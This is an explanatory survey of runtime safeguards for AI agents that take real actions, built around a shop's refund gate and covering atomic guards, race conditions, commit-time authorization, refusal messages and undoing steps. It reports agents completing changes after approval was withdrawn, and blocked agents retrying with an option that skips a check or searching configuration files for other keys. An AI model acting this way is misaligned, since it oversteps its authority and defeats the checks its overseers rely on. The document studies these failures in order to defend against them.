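Here c is the average cost of the plan, q is the share of tasks it completes safely without a person, and r is its estimated rate of unsafe commits. ν is the weight given to risk, so a higher ν makes the controller more cautious. If a plan led to k unsafe commits in n training cases, then r = (k + ½) / (n + 1). A plan with no unsafe commits in 24 cases therefore has an estimated rate of 2 per cent instead of zero.

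In the study, a check of A′ costs 1 unit, the guard 2, a reading of B 3 and a person 10. The effect of ν is easy to see with the average test results of two plans. A single check of A′ has q = 0.50 and r = 0.33, while a single reading of B has q = 0.46 and r = 0.165. If deferral has no risk, the scores are:

| Price of risk ν | Check A′ | Read B | Defer | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 10 | Check A′ |
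| 20 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 10 | Read B |
| 60 | 18.8 | 11.1 | 10 | Defer |

Zheng and colleagues set ν for a given risk target by testing settings on the calibration templates, starting with the most cautious and moving to more permissive ones. They stopped at the first setting whose unsafe rate might be above the target and kept the one before it. This worked for a target of 5 per cent. Eight templates were too few to show that the unsafe rate met a target of 1 or 2 per cent, so the controller deferred almost everything at those targets.

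These are the test results for the main policies, in percentages of all proposals except for cost:

| Policy | Unsafe commits | Completed safely without a person | Deferred | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 44.2 | 55.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B reads A′ | 33.2 | 50.3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Majority of three such checks | 33.3 | 50.0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Both models read A′ | 27.8 | 40.6 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Qwen3-4B reads B | 16.5 | 45.6 | 0 | 3.00 |
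| Guard, or deferral if there is none | 6.7 | 40.7 | 41.0 | 6.10 |
| Guard, then Qwen3-4B reads B | 0.8 | 31.4 | 56.2 | 8.82 |
| Portfolio, 5 per cent target | 1.9 | 38.2 | 31.4 | 4.96 |
| Portfolio, budget of one reading of B | 5.7 | 45.3 | 16.6 | 3.37 |
| Always defer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 9.99 |

Asking the same model three times tripled the cost without any benefit. The portfolio with the 5 per cent target had an unsafe rate of 1.9 per cent, but it sent nearly a third of proposals to a person, and those reviews made up more than half of its cost. Running the guard and then reading B was safer, at 0.8 per cent, but it sent over half of proposals to a person. Which is better depends on what a review costs and how much damage an unsafe commit does. With roughly the budget of one reading of B, the portfolio cut unsafe commits from 16.5 to 5.7 per cent while completing about as many tasks.

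A controller can also choose evidence according to which possibilities that evidence would rule out. In *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026), the controller lists the situations that are still plausible and commits only if the action is safe in all of them. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder of temporary files but cannot rule out that colleagues now use it. The controller then picks a harmless check that would settle the question, such as looking up who owns the folder. If no check is worthwhile, it defers or abandons the action.

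The probability of an unsafe commit is at most α + β, where α is the chosen error level for wrongly ruling out the true situation, and β is the probability that the program never listed it as a possibility. In a simulation with α at 5 per cent, *SafeCommit*'s unsafe-commit rate was 2.6 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent for a method that picked a reading at random. The true situation was always on the list in that test, so β was zero, which might be hard to achieve in a real deployment.

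The gate is still necessary even if the agent itself is given the better evidence. Zheng and colleagues let the agent revise each of 192 unsafe proposals once. After the agent read A′, 92.2 per cent were still unsafe, and after it read B, 69.8 per cent were. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) similarly reports that agents scored almost perfectly when asked about risks in general, but often took the risky action when faced with a specific case.

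### Tests on a live database

The replayed tests don't cover changes that happen between the check and the action. To study these, Zheng and colleagues connected the gate to a working service with an SQLite database (a database stored in a single file). The tasks were changing the database's structure, switching to a new snapshot of the data and restarting failed jobs. The researchers ran 216 episodes for each of eight policies, each starting from an identical copy of the database.

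A partial guard checked the technical state and looked for duplicates, but did not check whether the action still had approval. A full guard checked every condition. Both ran as atomic guards, inside the transaction that made the change, and the partial guard also ran as a separate step beforehand.

| Policy | Unsafe commits (%) | Safely completed (%) | Deferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 20.8 | 79.2 | 0 |
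| Two models, both reading the shared cache | 9.3 | 48.6 | 0 |
| Two models, one reading B | 5.6 | 40.7 | 0 |
| Partial guard as a separate step before the change | 16.2 | 80.6 | 0 |
| Partial guard, atomic | 13.0 | 81.0 | 0 |
| Two models, one reading B, plus atomic partial guard | 2.8 | 41.2 | 0 |
| Portfolio plus atomic partial guard | 4.2 | 68.5 | 16.7 |
| Full atomic guard | 0.0 | 81.0 | 0 |

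In 36 of the episodes, a second program changed the database between the gate's last check and the action. Every policy that relied only on models then made the same 12 unsafe commits. Reading B did not help, because B had been correct when the model read it. The partial guard allowed 16 unsafe commits as a separate step and 9 as an atomic guard, while the full atomic guard allowed none. In the 9 cases, someone had revoked the approval or broken another condition that the partial guard did not cover.

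Zheng and colleagues forced this race, so their test shows that the check-to-effect gap exists but not how often it matters. In a smaller test with random delays, 4 of 20 episodes for each policy had such a race, and 3 ended in an unsafe commit.

The smaller differences in the table are uncertain. Zheng and colleagues planned three comparisons in advance: a shared against an independent reading, a separate against an atomic partial guard, and the portfolio against the vote with the same guard. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, partly because the study had only twelve distinct task types. Phi-4-mini also rejected almost every change to the database's structure whatever it read, which made the first comparison harder to interpret. The case for the full atomic guard does not depend on these comparisons, because a check that runs inside the transaction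 leaves no time for another program to intervene.

Some episodes tested lost replies, where the service made the change but closed the connection before answering. When the gate retried with the same request identifier, the service returned its stored reply, and none of the 96 retries caused a second effect. Without identifiers, the policy that never checked made four unsafe duplicate snapshot switches. The database itself rejected duplicates of the other two operations.

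Zheng and colleagues measured the delays in a subset of 72 episodes, on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Guards decided in milliseconds. The times for the model-based policies are much longer, partly because the machine could hold only one model at a time:

| Policy | Median delay | Slowest 5 per cent, at least | Median without loading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, shared cache | 6.09 s | 7.65 s | 2.44 s |
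| Two models, one reading B | 6.38 s | 7.97 s | 2.43 s |
| Portfolio | 3.44 s | 4.30 s | 1.34 s |

A customer could wait six seconds for a refund decision, but a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second would cover 90 metres in that time. Faster hardware would shorten the delays, though probably not enough for a control loop that sends commands many times a second.

### Where the results stop holding

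The 1.9 per cent figure is for kinds of fault that the controller had encountered in training. When Zheng and colleagues left one kind out of the training data and tested on it, the unsafe rate was far above the 5 per cent target for two of the six kinds, at 26 per cent for earlier commits with an unclear result and 16 per cent for partly completed updates. The rate stayed below 5 per cent for the other four, but for one of these, a stale A and A′, this was only because the controller deferred everything. The controller also deferred everything when the test tasks came from access management or data pipelines and the training tasks did not.

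This is a serious limitation, because the incidents an operator most needs to catch are often of a new kind. The controller does not detect that the faults have changed. The shop would have to recalibrate the controller after adding a tool or data source, or after an unfamiliar incident, and defer more cases until it had enough new data.

An independent source also showed no benefit in an outside test. Zheng and colleagues took 240 questions from FinQA, a set of questions about company finances that require calculation from a table. They corrupted some of the tables and gave the checkers either the corrupted version or a correct independent one. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. Qwen3-4B approved 17 per cent of the wrong answers with the corrupted table and 20 per cent with the correct one. These models apparently could not do the calculations well enough to use the better evidence. Operators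 should test whether their checker can interpret the data before adding an independent source.

All the models in the study are small (4 to 10 billion parameters) and ran in compressed form on a laptop. An early version of the instructions made both checkers treat any change of version number as a reason to reject, which Zheng and colleagues corrected after a pilot. A stronger model would probably make better use of B, but it would be no better at detecting a revoked approval when the cache still shows the old one. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors are highly correlated, which is another reason not to expect larger models to make a shared source safe.

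The costs of 3 units for an independent reading and 10 for a person are also assumptions, not taken from real bills. When Zheng and colleagues varied both prices, the mix of plans changed but the unsafe rate stayed between 1.7 and 2.6 per cent. That is reassuring about safety, but a real business's total costs could be quite different from those in the table.

It is harder to accept the study's assumption that the simulated person never approves a bad action, which makes every deferred case safe. The portfolio with the 5 per cent target deferred 31.4 per cent of proposals. If reviewers let an unsafe action through in only 5 per cent of those cases, the unsafe rate would rise by about 1.6 percentage points, from 1.9 to 3.5 per cent. The rate would rise more for policies that defer more, so the ranking could change.

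Finally, the study gives the controller the lineage of each source. In a real company, somebody has to trace it, and two databases with different names may copy from the same third one. Bara points out that even a complete record of known sources can't rule out an unrecorded common cause, and that people may misreport where their information came from.

### An order of choice

Despite these limits, the results support a fairly clear order of preference. If the system that makes the change can check the whole constraint in the same transaction, a full atomic guard is the best option. In the live test, it made no unsafe commits, completed as many tasks as any other policy and took milliseconds. Zheng and colleagues found no advantage in adding model checks to it. The shop can use this guard for its refund limits because its own database can hold every fact they depend on.

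A guard can often check only some of the conditions. It should still check those, and independent evidence should cover the rest. In the case of the torn coat, a second model looking at the customer's photograph adds little, but a damage report from the delivery company doesn't depend on that photograph. For a vehicle, a radar reading is better than a second camera behind the same dirty windscreen. *RegenHarness* (2026), a system for controlling robots, checks the result of an action, where possible, with sources independent of the component that performed it.

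*Loop Engineering* (2026), on agents that write and install software, calls a check source-independent if it reads from a different system than the one that started the action. For instance, after an agent requests the installation of a new version, the check reads which version is running. The second source does not have to involve another model or company.

To make such choices, the gate needs each fact's lineage as well as its value. Zheng and colleagues recommend that every tool result include an identifier, its upstream sources, the time of observation and the health of the source. Checks that share a lineage should then count as one, even if different models perform them. In the shop's register, the source field for refunded(o) would need to contain "cache, copied from the order database at 14:00" rather than just "order database". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly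 recommends that any claim of verification include what was checked and where.

Deferral is for the remaining cases, such as when B is down or the fault is unfamiliar. It protects the shop only if the reviewer has better evidence than the gate had. A staff member who opens the cached page for order 7731 won't see a refund either, so the deferred case should include the payment company's statement.

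## Tying an approval to the exact action at the moment it takes effect

Good evidence can still go out of date between the check and the payment. Suppose the shop has refunded 850 euros today and runs two copies of its gate, so that it can serve two customers at once. Each copy receives a proposal for 100 euros:

| Step | First copy | Second copy | T in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads T = 850 | | 850 |
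| 2 | | Reads T = 850 | 850 |
| 3 | 850 + 100 = 950, so it commits | | 850 |
| 4 | | 850 + 100 = 950, so it commits | 850 |
| 5 | Writes T = 950 | | 950 |
| 6 | | Writes T = 950 | 950 |

Each copy decided correctly for the total it had read, but the shop has paid 1,050 euros. The register is also wrong because the second copy overwrote the first copy's total, so the gate would now allow another 50 euros. The interval between reading T and paying is the check-to-effect gap, which security engineers call time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU.

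### Locks, version tests and reservations

One remedy is a lock. The first copy locks T before reading it, and the second copy has to wait. By the time the second copy reads T, the total is 950, so it calculates 1,050 and blocks the refund. Locking delays actions, and it can cause deadlock when an action needs two locks, because two copies that take them in opposite orders can end up waiting for each other forever. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) avoids deadlock by making every action take its locks in the same fixed order.

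With a version test, neither copy has to wait for the other. Both read T = 850 at version 37, and each sends the database a request to write 950 only if T is still at version 37. The first request succeeds and moves T to version 38. The second fails, so that copy reads T again and blocks the refund. Web services offer the same test through the If-Match header.

A version test causes repeated work. When Santos-Grueiro sent bursts of sixteen simultaneous requests for one record, exactly one in each burst succeeded, because it changed the version that the other fifteen relied on. The test also rejects, at first, actions that are harmless together. Two refunds of 70 euros would bring the total to 990, within the limit, but the second would still fail and need a retry.

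Reserving a refund in the register, by adding it to T before the payment, also prevents the race. The first copy reserves 100 of the 150 euros left for the day, so the second copy finds only 50 left and blocks its refund. Two refunds of 70 euros would both succeed. Updating the balance still needs a brief lock or a version test, and each reservation must be usable only once. If a payment never happens, the money reserved for it stays unavailable to other customers until somebody releases it.

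All three methods work only if everyone uses them. If a staff member issues a refund by hand without taking the lock or updating the version, the race condition can occur again.

### The five parts of a justification

These methods protect the total, but a refund may also depend on a manager's approval. If the manager withdraws the approval while the order stays the same, a version test on the order still passes. Santos-Grueiro addresses this with commit-time authorization, in which the sink allows an action only if at least one complete justification for that exact action is valid at the commit point.

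A justification J = (g, P, O, b, e) has five parts, and different owners can supply them:

| Part | Test at the commit point | For a 150-euro refund |
|---|---|---|
| Grant (g) | An approval covers this exact effect and is still live | The manager's approval |
| Premises (P) | The facts behind the approval are unchanged | Order 7731 is still at version 12 |
| Dependencies (O) | The required earlier steps are complete | The damage report has arrived |
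| Binding (b) | The request matches the approved effect | 150 euros, order 7731, original card |
| Eligibility (e) | The route of the request is still permitted | Nobody has cancelled the agent's task |

A policy can omit premises, dependencies or eligibility where they are irrelevant, but it must always require a grant and a binding. The validity condition is

Valid(J) = Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b) ∧ Eligible(e),

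where ∧ means "and". The last five terms are the tests in the table. Shape requires each necessary part to appear exactly once. Trusted requires a genuine claim from an issuer with the right to make it, so the order database can't issue an approval. Coherent requires every claim to name the same justification J.

The action can go ahead if any J passes. If two managers have separately approved the refund and one changes her mind, the other approval is enough.

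### Why current facts must not be mixed

The Coherent condition is the least obvious one. Santos-Grueiro explains it with an agent that wants to change the status of ticket 42:

| Event | Ticket version | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person gives approval 3 | 7 | Live, for version 7 | |
| Somebody edits the ticket | 8 | Live, for version 7 | |
| A person gives approval 4 | 8 | Live, for version 7 | Live, for version 8 |
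| That person withdraws approval 4 | 8 | Live, for version 7 | Withdrawn |

Suppose a gate checks each part separately. It looks for a live approval and finds approval 3. It then looks for a current claim about the ticket's version and finds the one issued with approval 4, which correctly gives version 8. Both are genuine and current, so the gate allows the change. But approval 3 was for a change to version 7, and the only approval for version 8 is gone.

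Checking each justification as a whole avoids this mistake, because a single justification must then satisfy every part. Approval 3 fails because its premise is out of date. Approval 4 fails because its grant is no longer live; if it were, its justification would pass. A mixture of the two fails because its claims refer to different justifications.

The same thing could happen in the shop if a customer changed the payout card after the first manager's approval. But Santos-Grueiro produced this kind of mixing only in constructed cases and found no example in a released product.

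### Approval failures in released products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about other approval failures in agent products, 13 of them in OpenClaw, two in Cursor and two in Claude Code. The makers have since fixed these flaws.

In five cases, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw would run a script that a user had approved even if someone had since rewritten it. In another case, a queued action went ahead even though the operator had tightened the policy in the meantime.

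In the other twelve cases, the approval didn't cover what the program did, even though nothing had changed. Cursor's installation dialog showed a command but hid some of its arguments. If a branch had the same name as the exact version the user had approved, Claude Code could install the latest version on that branch instead.

The approvals in these twelve failures were still live, so rechecking that would not have prevented them. The gate also has to compare the approval with the exact request, including every argument. The advisories can't show how common either failure is, because most concern one product and Santos-Grueiro selected them for this pattern.

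### Agents with and without a notice

Santos-Grueiro's test of five models with the authorization rule in their prompts also measured whether a notice helps. The 18 tasks involved lasting changes to local services, and an approval or a related fact changed partway through. The agent received no signal in some runs, and in others it received a notice or had a tool to query the current status.

The table shows how many runs on an ungated path completed the task without authorization. Each cell covers 36 runs, except those for Claude Fable 5, whose provider refused some requests.

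| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

A notice worked well for the three strongest models. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures happened because it sent the change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but the other models used it in at most half of their runs.

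In 22 of the 36 runs in the "no signal" column, the agent could not have discovered the change, so any task it completed was necessarily unauthorized. In the other 14, its ordinary tools could have revealed the change, but GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 without authority and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 9.

A task-completion score can miss this problem. In three tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the official scorer gave full credit for changes made after the customer's authority had ended, because it checks only the final state of the database.

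### Tests with LangChain and OpenHands

In LangChain, the agent requests a change, the program pauses for approval, and the change goes ahead once approved, without another model turn. Santos-Grueiro altered the approval or the ticket during this pause, and LangChain's normal path applied all 28 resulting unauthorized changes. In matching runs with CommitGate and a protected ticket service, none of the 28 went through.

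An approval can also go out of date without outside interference. All five models put two changes, both approved for version 7 of a ticket, into one message. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second approval no longer matched the current version. LangChain applied both changes, while the protected service refused the second.

This strictness can be excessive. In one test, the protected service refused several changes after somebody edited a ticket field the agent had never read, because the policy tied each approval to the whole ticket. The shop should therefore tie a refund's approval to the amount, the card and the order's payment status, but not to details such as delivery notes.

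The OpenHands test covered a longer task, in which agents fixed bugs in a software library and published the result. With only a version test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published all 12 versions whose approval had been withdrawn. All of these versions had passed their software tests. With the gate, the three models published no versions without approval and all 12 with a valid approval. The two smaller models rarely got as far as publishing, so the test provides little evidence about them.

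These perfect scores are partly built in, since the gate and the test's judge apply the same policy. A comparison of different safeguards is more informative. In a test with separate approval and ticket services, Santos-Grueiro ran four of them in two situations:

| Safeguard | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn after it |
|---|---|---|
| Version test on the ticket | Unauthorized change | Unauthorized change |
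| The client rechecks both services | Stopped | Unauthorized change |
| A recheck just before the write, but separate from it | Stopped | Unauthorized change |
| CommitGate with a single-use reservation | Stopped | Stopped |

Checking later helps, but only a check that can't be separated from the change closes the gap between the two. This agrees with Zheng and colleagues' live database test, where only the full atomic guard stopped every forced race.

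CommitGate itself is not essential. Services that checked the whole condition in their own write operation were equally safe without it.

### The added delay

Checking a justification, issuing a reservation and using it took a median of 47 to 57 milliseconds. CommitGate added less than 1 millisecond of this on average over a simpler program that applied the same policy. That difference is the time added by Santos-Grueiro's format for justifications, not by the whole protection.

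A reservation must also last long enough for the agent to use it. In one desktop test with sixteen workers, a client that was slow to send requests led to a median delay of 342 milliseconds between issuing a reservation and using it. Almost every reservation with a 100-millisecond limit expired. When each worker had its own client process, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95 per cent of requests for different records finished in time. An operator should measure this delay under load before choosing the limit.

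### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro proved the main properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The central theorem states that every action the sink commits had a complete, valid justification at that moment. Another states that a reservation works once and only for its own action. They rest on several assumptions:

- Every protected action goes through the sink, which checks and acts in one indivisible step.
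- The policy lists every fact that matters.
- Issuers make honest claims, nobody can forge a claim, and each justification has a unique identifier.
- For reservations, the services' clocks agree within a known margin.

Lean also checked counterexamples in which an assumption fails. For instance, if the policy is incomplete, even an atomic sink allows a forbidden action. If an issuer reuses an identifier, a mixture of approvals 3 and 4 can look like a single valid justification.

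The proofs are about a mathematical model, and nobody has proved that the Python services behave like the model. The model doesn't cover crash recovery or policy changes. Santos-Grueiro also notes that the two prototypes linking separate services don't meet the assumption about honest issuing, so the theorem that rules out mixed approvals doesn't apply to them.

According to Santos-Grueiro, a competing paper by Shu reimplemented the design and reported that 44.5 per cent of commits were invalid. Santos-Grueiro objects that the reimplementation used a different policy and sink. These differences could well explain the result, but an independent test of the original code would be better evidence than either side's account.

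### How often agents leave a gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for the same gap in ordinary agent tasks. They built TOCTOU-Bench from 66 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and judged by hand whether a correct solution to each task reads something and later relies on it not having changed. This was true of 56 tasks, or 85 per cent. These are tasks where a race could occur, so the rate of actual failures could be far lower.

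They tried three defences with GPT-4o as the agent:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions reduced the number of plans with a gap from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls found 14 per cent of the gaps in the agent's own plans.
- Fusing two tool calls into one cut the average interval between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent. The 12 per cent probably counts only the gaps that the monitor found, because 14 per cent of 55 is about 8 runs, and 8 out of 66 is 12 per cent. The fused tools are the most useful of the three because they remove the model's reasoning step between the check and the action. But another program can still change the data in the remaining 0.07 seconds unless the service itself combines the two steps.

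Web pages make the problem worse, because they change while the agent is thinking. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. In one case, the agent is allowed to spend at most 600 dollars on a ticket. It sees a price of 500 dollars and decides to buy, but the price rises to 700 before the agent clicks.

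All ten agents failed when prices or other values changed, and when something such as a one-time password expired. Seven also clicked the wrong item when the layout shifted. The other three avoided this because they identify a button by its place in the page's code instead of its position on the screen.

Jiang and colleagues added a defence to one of the agents. The defence records changes to the page while the agent plans, and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the defence, and a warning in the prompt made no difference. With the defence, it never failed in ten runs of each case. The defence added less than 0.05 seconds per action.

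A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between this check and the click. If the agent's planning time is spread evenly between a and b seconds and the gap lasts w seconds, an attacker who changes the page at the best moment succeeds with probability

w / (b − a) = 0.13 / (15 − 10) ≈ 2.6 per cent.

The attack succeeded twice in one set of 1,000 real attempts and three times in another. The risk is small for a single purchase, but a page with thousands of automated visitors would still succeed against some of them. The defence may also cancel harmless actions when an advertisement refreshes, and the tests did not measure how often. For purchases, the seller's server could close the gap completely by accepting a maximum price with the order and checking it in the same operation.

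### Protecting the agent's reasoning as well

Cognitive serializability, a stricter standard proposed by He and Yu, requires everything the agent was shown while deciding to be unchanged at one common moment and to stay unchanged until the database has safely stored the effect. Suppose the agent approves a refund because the customer wrote that the coat was torn, and the customer then corrects the message. The refund might still meet every constraint, but the reason for it is gone. The stricter standard would stop the payment, as long as the system had recorded the message as an input.

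The rule can also block actions unnecessarily. If the agent was shown today's total, any other refund made during its reasoning would change that total and cancel this one. He and Yu therefore offer a weaker version, which accepts changes if the action still passes a joint check of all the current facts.

The check must be joint because two changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination. Suppose a refund of 100 euros passes when T is 850 and the limit is 1,000. It still passes if only T rises, to 890 (890 + 100 = 990), or if only the limit falls, to 950 (850 + 100 = 950). If both change, the total of 990 exceeds the limit of 950, so the refund must fail.

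He and Yu tested a prototype with simulated agents in 28 scenarios, such as a withdrawn certificate or a repeated request. They report that it handled all 28 correctly and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds. When 20 per cent of transactions had changed inputs, the strict version committed 80.1 per cent and the weaker one 92.8 per cent.

These results are hard to rely on because one of them is arithmetically impossible. The paper lists an order for 60 units as correctly admitted, with 45 units already outstanding and a cap of 80, on the grounds that 60 + 45 ≤ 80. The sum is 105, and the paper elsewhere uses the same numbers as an example of an order that must fail. The highest reported speed, 1,842 transactions a second, presumably excludes the agents' thinking time, because 32 agents that think for an average of 1.4 seconds can complete only about 23 transactions a second.

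Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, proposes a simpler system that never stores permission to act. It works out the permission again from current facts before each action, then executes the action, denies it, or halts if a necessary fact is missing or too uncertain. After a halt, the system looks for the missing fact and tries again. Halting is close to deferral, and this recovery loop is the main addition.

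Fernandez provides pseudocode and proofs and leaves testing for future work. The published loop is meant to close the gap between checking an action and executing it, but it still has that gap because it reads the state, evaluates the permission, checks for changes and executes in separate steps. Two copies of the loop could both read a total of 850 and both pay 100 euros. Fernandez relies on an earlier paper for the requirement that decision and action be indivisible, so an engineer would have to add an atomic guard to the loop.

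### When approval and payment belong to different organisations

One database transaction can't cover two companies. Suppose the shop hires a fraud-checking firm to approve refunds, and a payment company pays them. The fraud firm may withdraw an approval just as the payment company is acting on it. Santos-Grueiro and He and Yu describe four ways for the fraud firm to make its approval dependable for long enough:

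| Method | What the fraud firm does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring reservation | Issues a single-use permission for this exact refund | A withdrawal may have no effect until the permission expires |
| Held approval | Promises to keep the approval unchanged until it has proof of the outcome | It can't withdraw in the meantime, and a missing outcome can block it indefinitely |
| Joint commit | Takes part in a protocol in which both companies first prepare and then commit | Both need compatible systems, and each may have to wait for the other |
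| Timed guarantee | Guarantees the approval until a stated time | Both need proven limits on clock error and on the duration of the payment |

Santos-Grueiro built the first. If a reservation lasts τ seconds and each clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the payment company can use it for at most τ + 2ε seconds after it is issued. With a 10-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, a refund could still go out almost 10 seconds after the fraud firm withdrew its approval. A shorter reservation reduces this delay but is more likely to expire before the company uses it.

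Santos-Grueiro used only a simulated clock to test withdrawing an approval during a reservation's lifetime. The permission was due to expire at tick 12, and the sink still accepted it at tick 12 although the approval had ended at tick 11. The researcher controlled both services, which ran on one machine or on two in the same data centre. The tests did not include a service outage or communication between distant data centres.

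If the payment company doesn't accept any of these arrangements, the shop's gate can use up the reservation itself and send the payment immediately, but a small gap remains until the payment company acts. He and Yu prove that no gate can remove this kind of uncertainty. When a situation with a valid approval looks identical to one where the approval has been withdrawn, a gate that ever commits in the first will sometimes commit in the second. To avoid ever committing on a withdrawn approval, the gate must refuse in both situations.

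The shop therefore has to decide how much delay it can accept after a withdrawal. It should agree with the fraud firm on that period and on who pays for a refund that goes out during it. For a refund of up to 200 euros, a few seconds may be acceptable. For a larger payment that nobody can recover, it is safer to hold the money until the fraud firm can no longer withdraw its approval.

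## Handling refusals, waiting and lost replies

Unlike a moving vehicle, a shop has time to decide what to do after its gate withholds an action. But the agent may try something else unless it gets a clear instruction. The right next step depends on why the payment hasn't gone through:

| Outcome | Has the shop paid? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | No | The agent changes its proposal or stops |
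| Deferred | Not yet | A person decides |
| Gate unavailable | No, unless a backup rule allows it | Wait, or use the backup rule |
| Outcome unknown | Perhaps | Find out, or repeat the request in a way that can't pay twice |

### What to tell the agent after a refusal

An agent that receives only the word "refused" has to guess what to do next. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, gives examples of what agents have done when blocked. When a check failed before a software release, one agent retried with an option that skips the check. Another got a login error and searched configuration files for other keys.

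A useful refusal includes the failed constraint and its values, whether the same proposal could pass later, and the permitted next steps. For the refused 180-euro refund in the register, the message would give the daily limit, today's total of 850 euros, the time the total resets, and the option of asking staff. If the message left out the option of asking staff, the agent might offer the customer 150 euros instead, and the rule of one refund per order would then block the remaining 30 euros tomorrow.

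*Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a gate that gives detailed reasons for its refusals. The system keeps a software project's requirements, design and test evidence in one file, and checks every change an AI agent proposes before saving it. If a change fails, the system returns an unsatisfiable (UNSAT) core, a minimal set of rules that caused the failure. In one example, an agent tries to mark a feature as delivered. The change passes the project's own four rules but fails a company-wide rule that every delivered feature must have tests, so the system returns that rule. The agent adds the location of the tests, tries again and succeeds.

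An agent can also test a change with the what_if command. Nidus applies the change to a temporary copy, runs every check, reports the result and deletes the copy. Ordinary refusals count against an agent and can eventually bar it from taking on new work, but trial checks do not count against it.

In the shop, a trial check would let the agent find out whether a refund is possible before promising it. Passing the check doesn't reserve any of the daily limit, so another refund may use it up first. The shop should log and limit trial checks, because a manipulated agent could use them to find out exactly what the gate allows.

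The shop's gate should return every failed constraint, not just a minimal set. If T is 900, a refund of 250 euros breaks both limits, and either one is enough to explain the refusal. An agent that learns only about the limit on a single refund would try 200 euros next and fail again.

Nidus took about half a second to check a change against 238 rules. It can evaluate the rules directly on known values, and needs its slower constraint solver only when someone edits the rules. Gorinevski reports that agents from three model families delivered verified work in their first session, but all the deployments were inside one organization. It is also unclear how much the detail in the refusals helped, because nobody compared detailed refusals with short ones.

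The gate should leave some reasons out of the refusal message it sends to the agent. If it blocks a refund because the customer matches a fraud pattern, an agent that is told the reason might reveal the pattern to the customer. The gate need only send a reference number and record the full reason in the register.

A refusal also needs a scope. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about coding agents and surveyed 115. They recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. "Not 180 euros today" leaves the agent free to propose the refund tomorrow, while "no refund for this order" also rules out other amounts and payment methods.

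The system should limit repeated attempts. When Claude Code's automatic check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without bypassing the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over, or the program ends if nobody is present. Because the agent can continue after a refusal, a mistaken block usually leads to only one more attempt. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, the check blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. Every revised proposal must still pass the gate, since most of the revised proposals in Zheng and colleagues' test were still unsafe.

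### Undoing earlier steps

A refusal can also come halfway through a task. Suppose a customer wants to exchange the torn coat for a cheaper one. The agent reserves the new coat, emails a return label and proposes a refund of the 30-euro difference. If the gate refuses the refund, the new coat is still reserved and the label has already been sent.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes the saga, a long-established remedy from databases that splits a long task into small transactions and gives each one a compensating action that can undo its effects. If a task makes a reservation and then emails the customer a label, cancelling the reservation compensates for the first step, but nothing can recall the email. A second email asking the customer to ignore the label only limits the confusion.

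*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that compensation is a separate action with its own permissions and ways to fail. It also restricts compensation for a step while a later step that depends on it is in place or under way. For example, the agent should not cancel the new coat's reservation if the coat has already left the warehouse.

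The cancellation therefore has to pass the gate too. *Agent libOS* (2026) likewise requires separate authorization for compensating actions. The shop's rules should allow the cancellation whenever they allow the reservation. Otherwise the agent could be unable to either finish or undo the exchange.

Letting a language model work out how to undo a step is also risky. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticizes an earlier system, SagaLLM, for doing this, because the model may choose the wrong action or inputs. The shop can instead define a compensating action for each tool in advance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* classifies actions as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorization for the last group. The order of the steps also matters. If the agent had left the email until after the refund, cancelling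 the reservation would have undone everything.

*Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 had any way to undo actions.

### The reviewer's queue

Deferred proposals wait for a person, and the delay grows quickly as that person approaches full capacity. Suppose a larger shop has one reviewer, who can handle μ cases an hour, and λ cases arrive. In the standard single-server queue, with random arrivals and exponentially distributed handling times, the mean delay from arrival to decision is

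1 / (μ − λ) hours.

For a reviewer who handles 12 cases an hour, this gives:

| Cases arriving per hour | Time the reviewer is busy | Mean delay | Cases that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | Under 1% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 14% |
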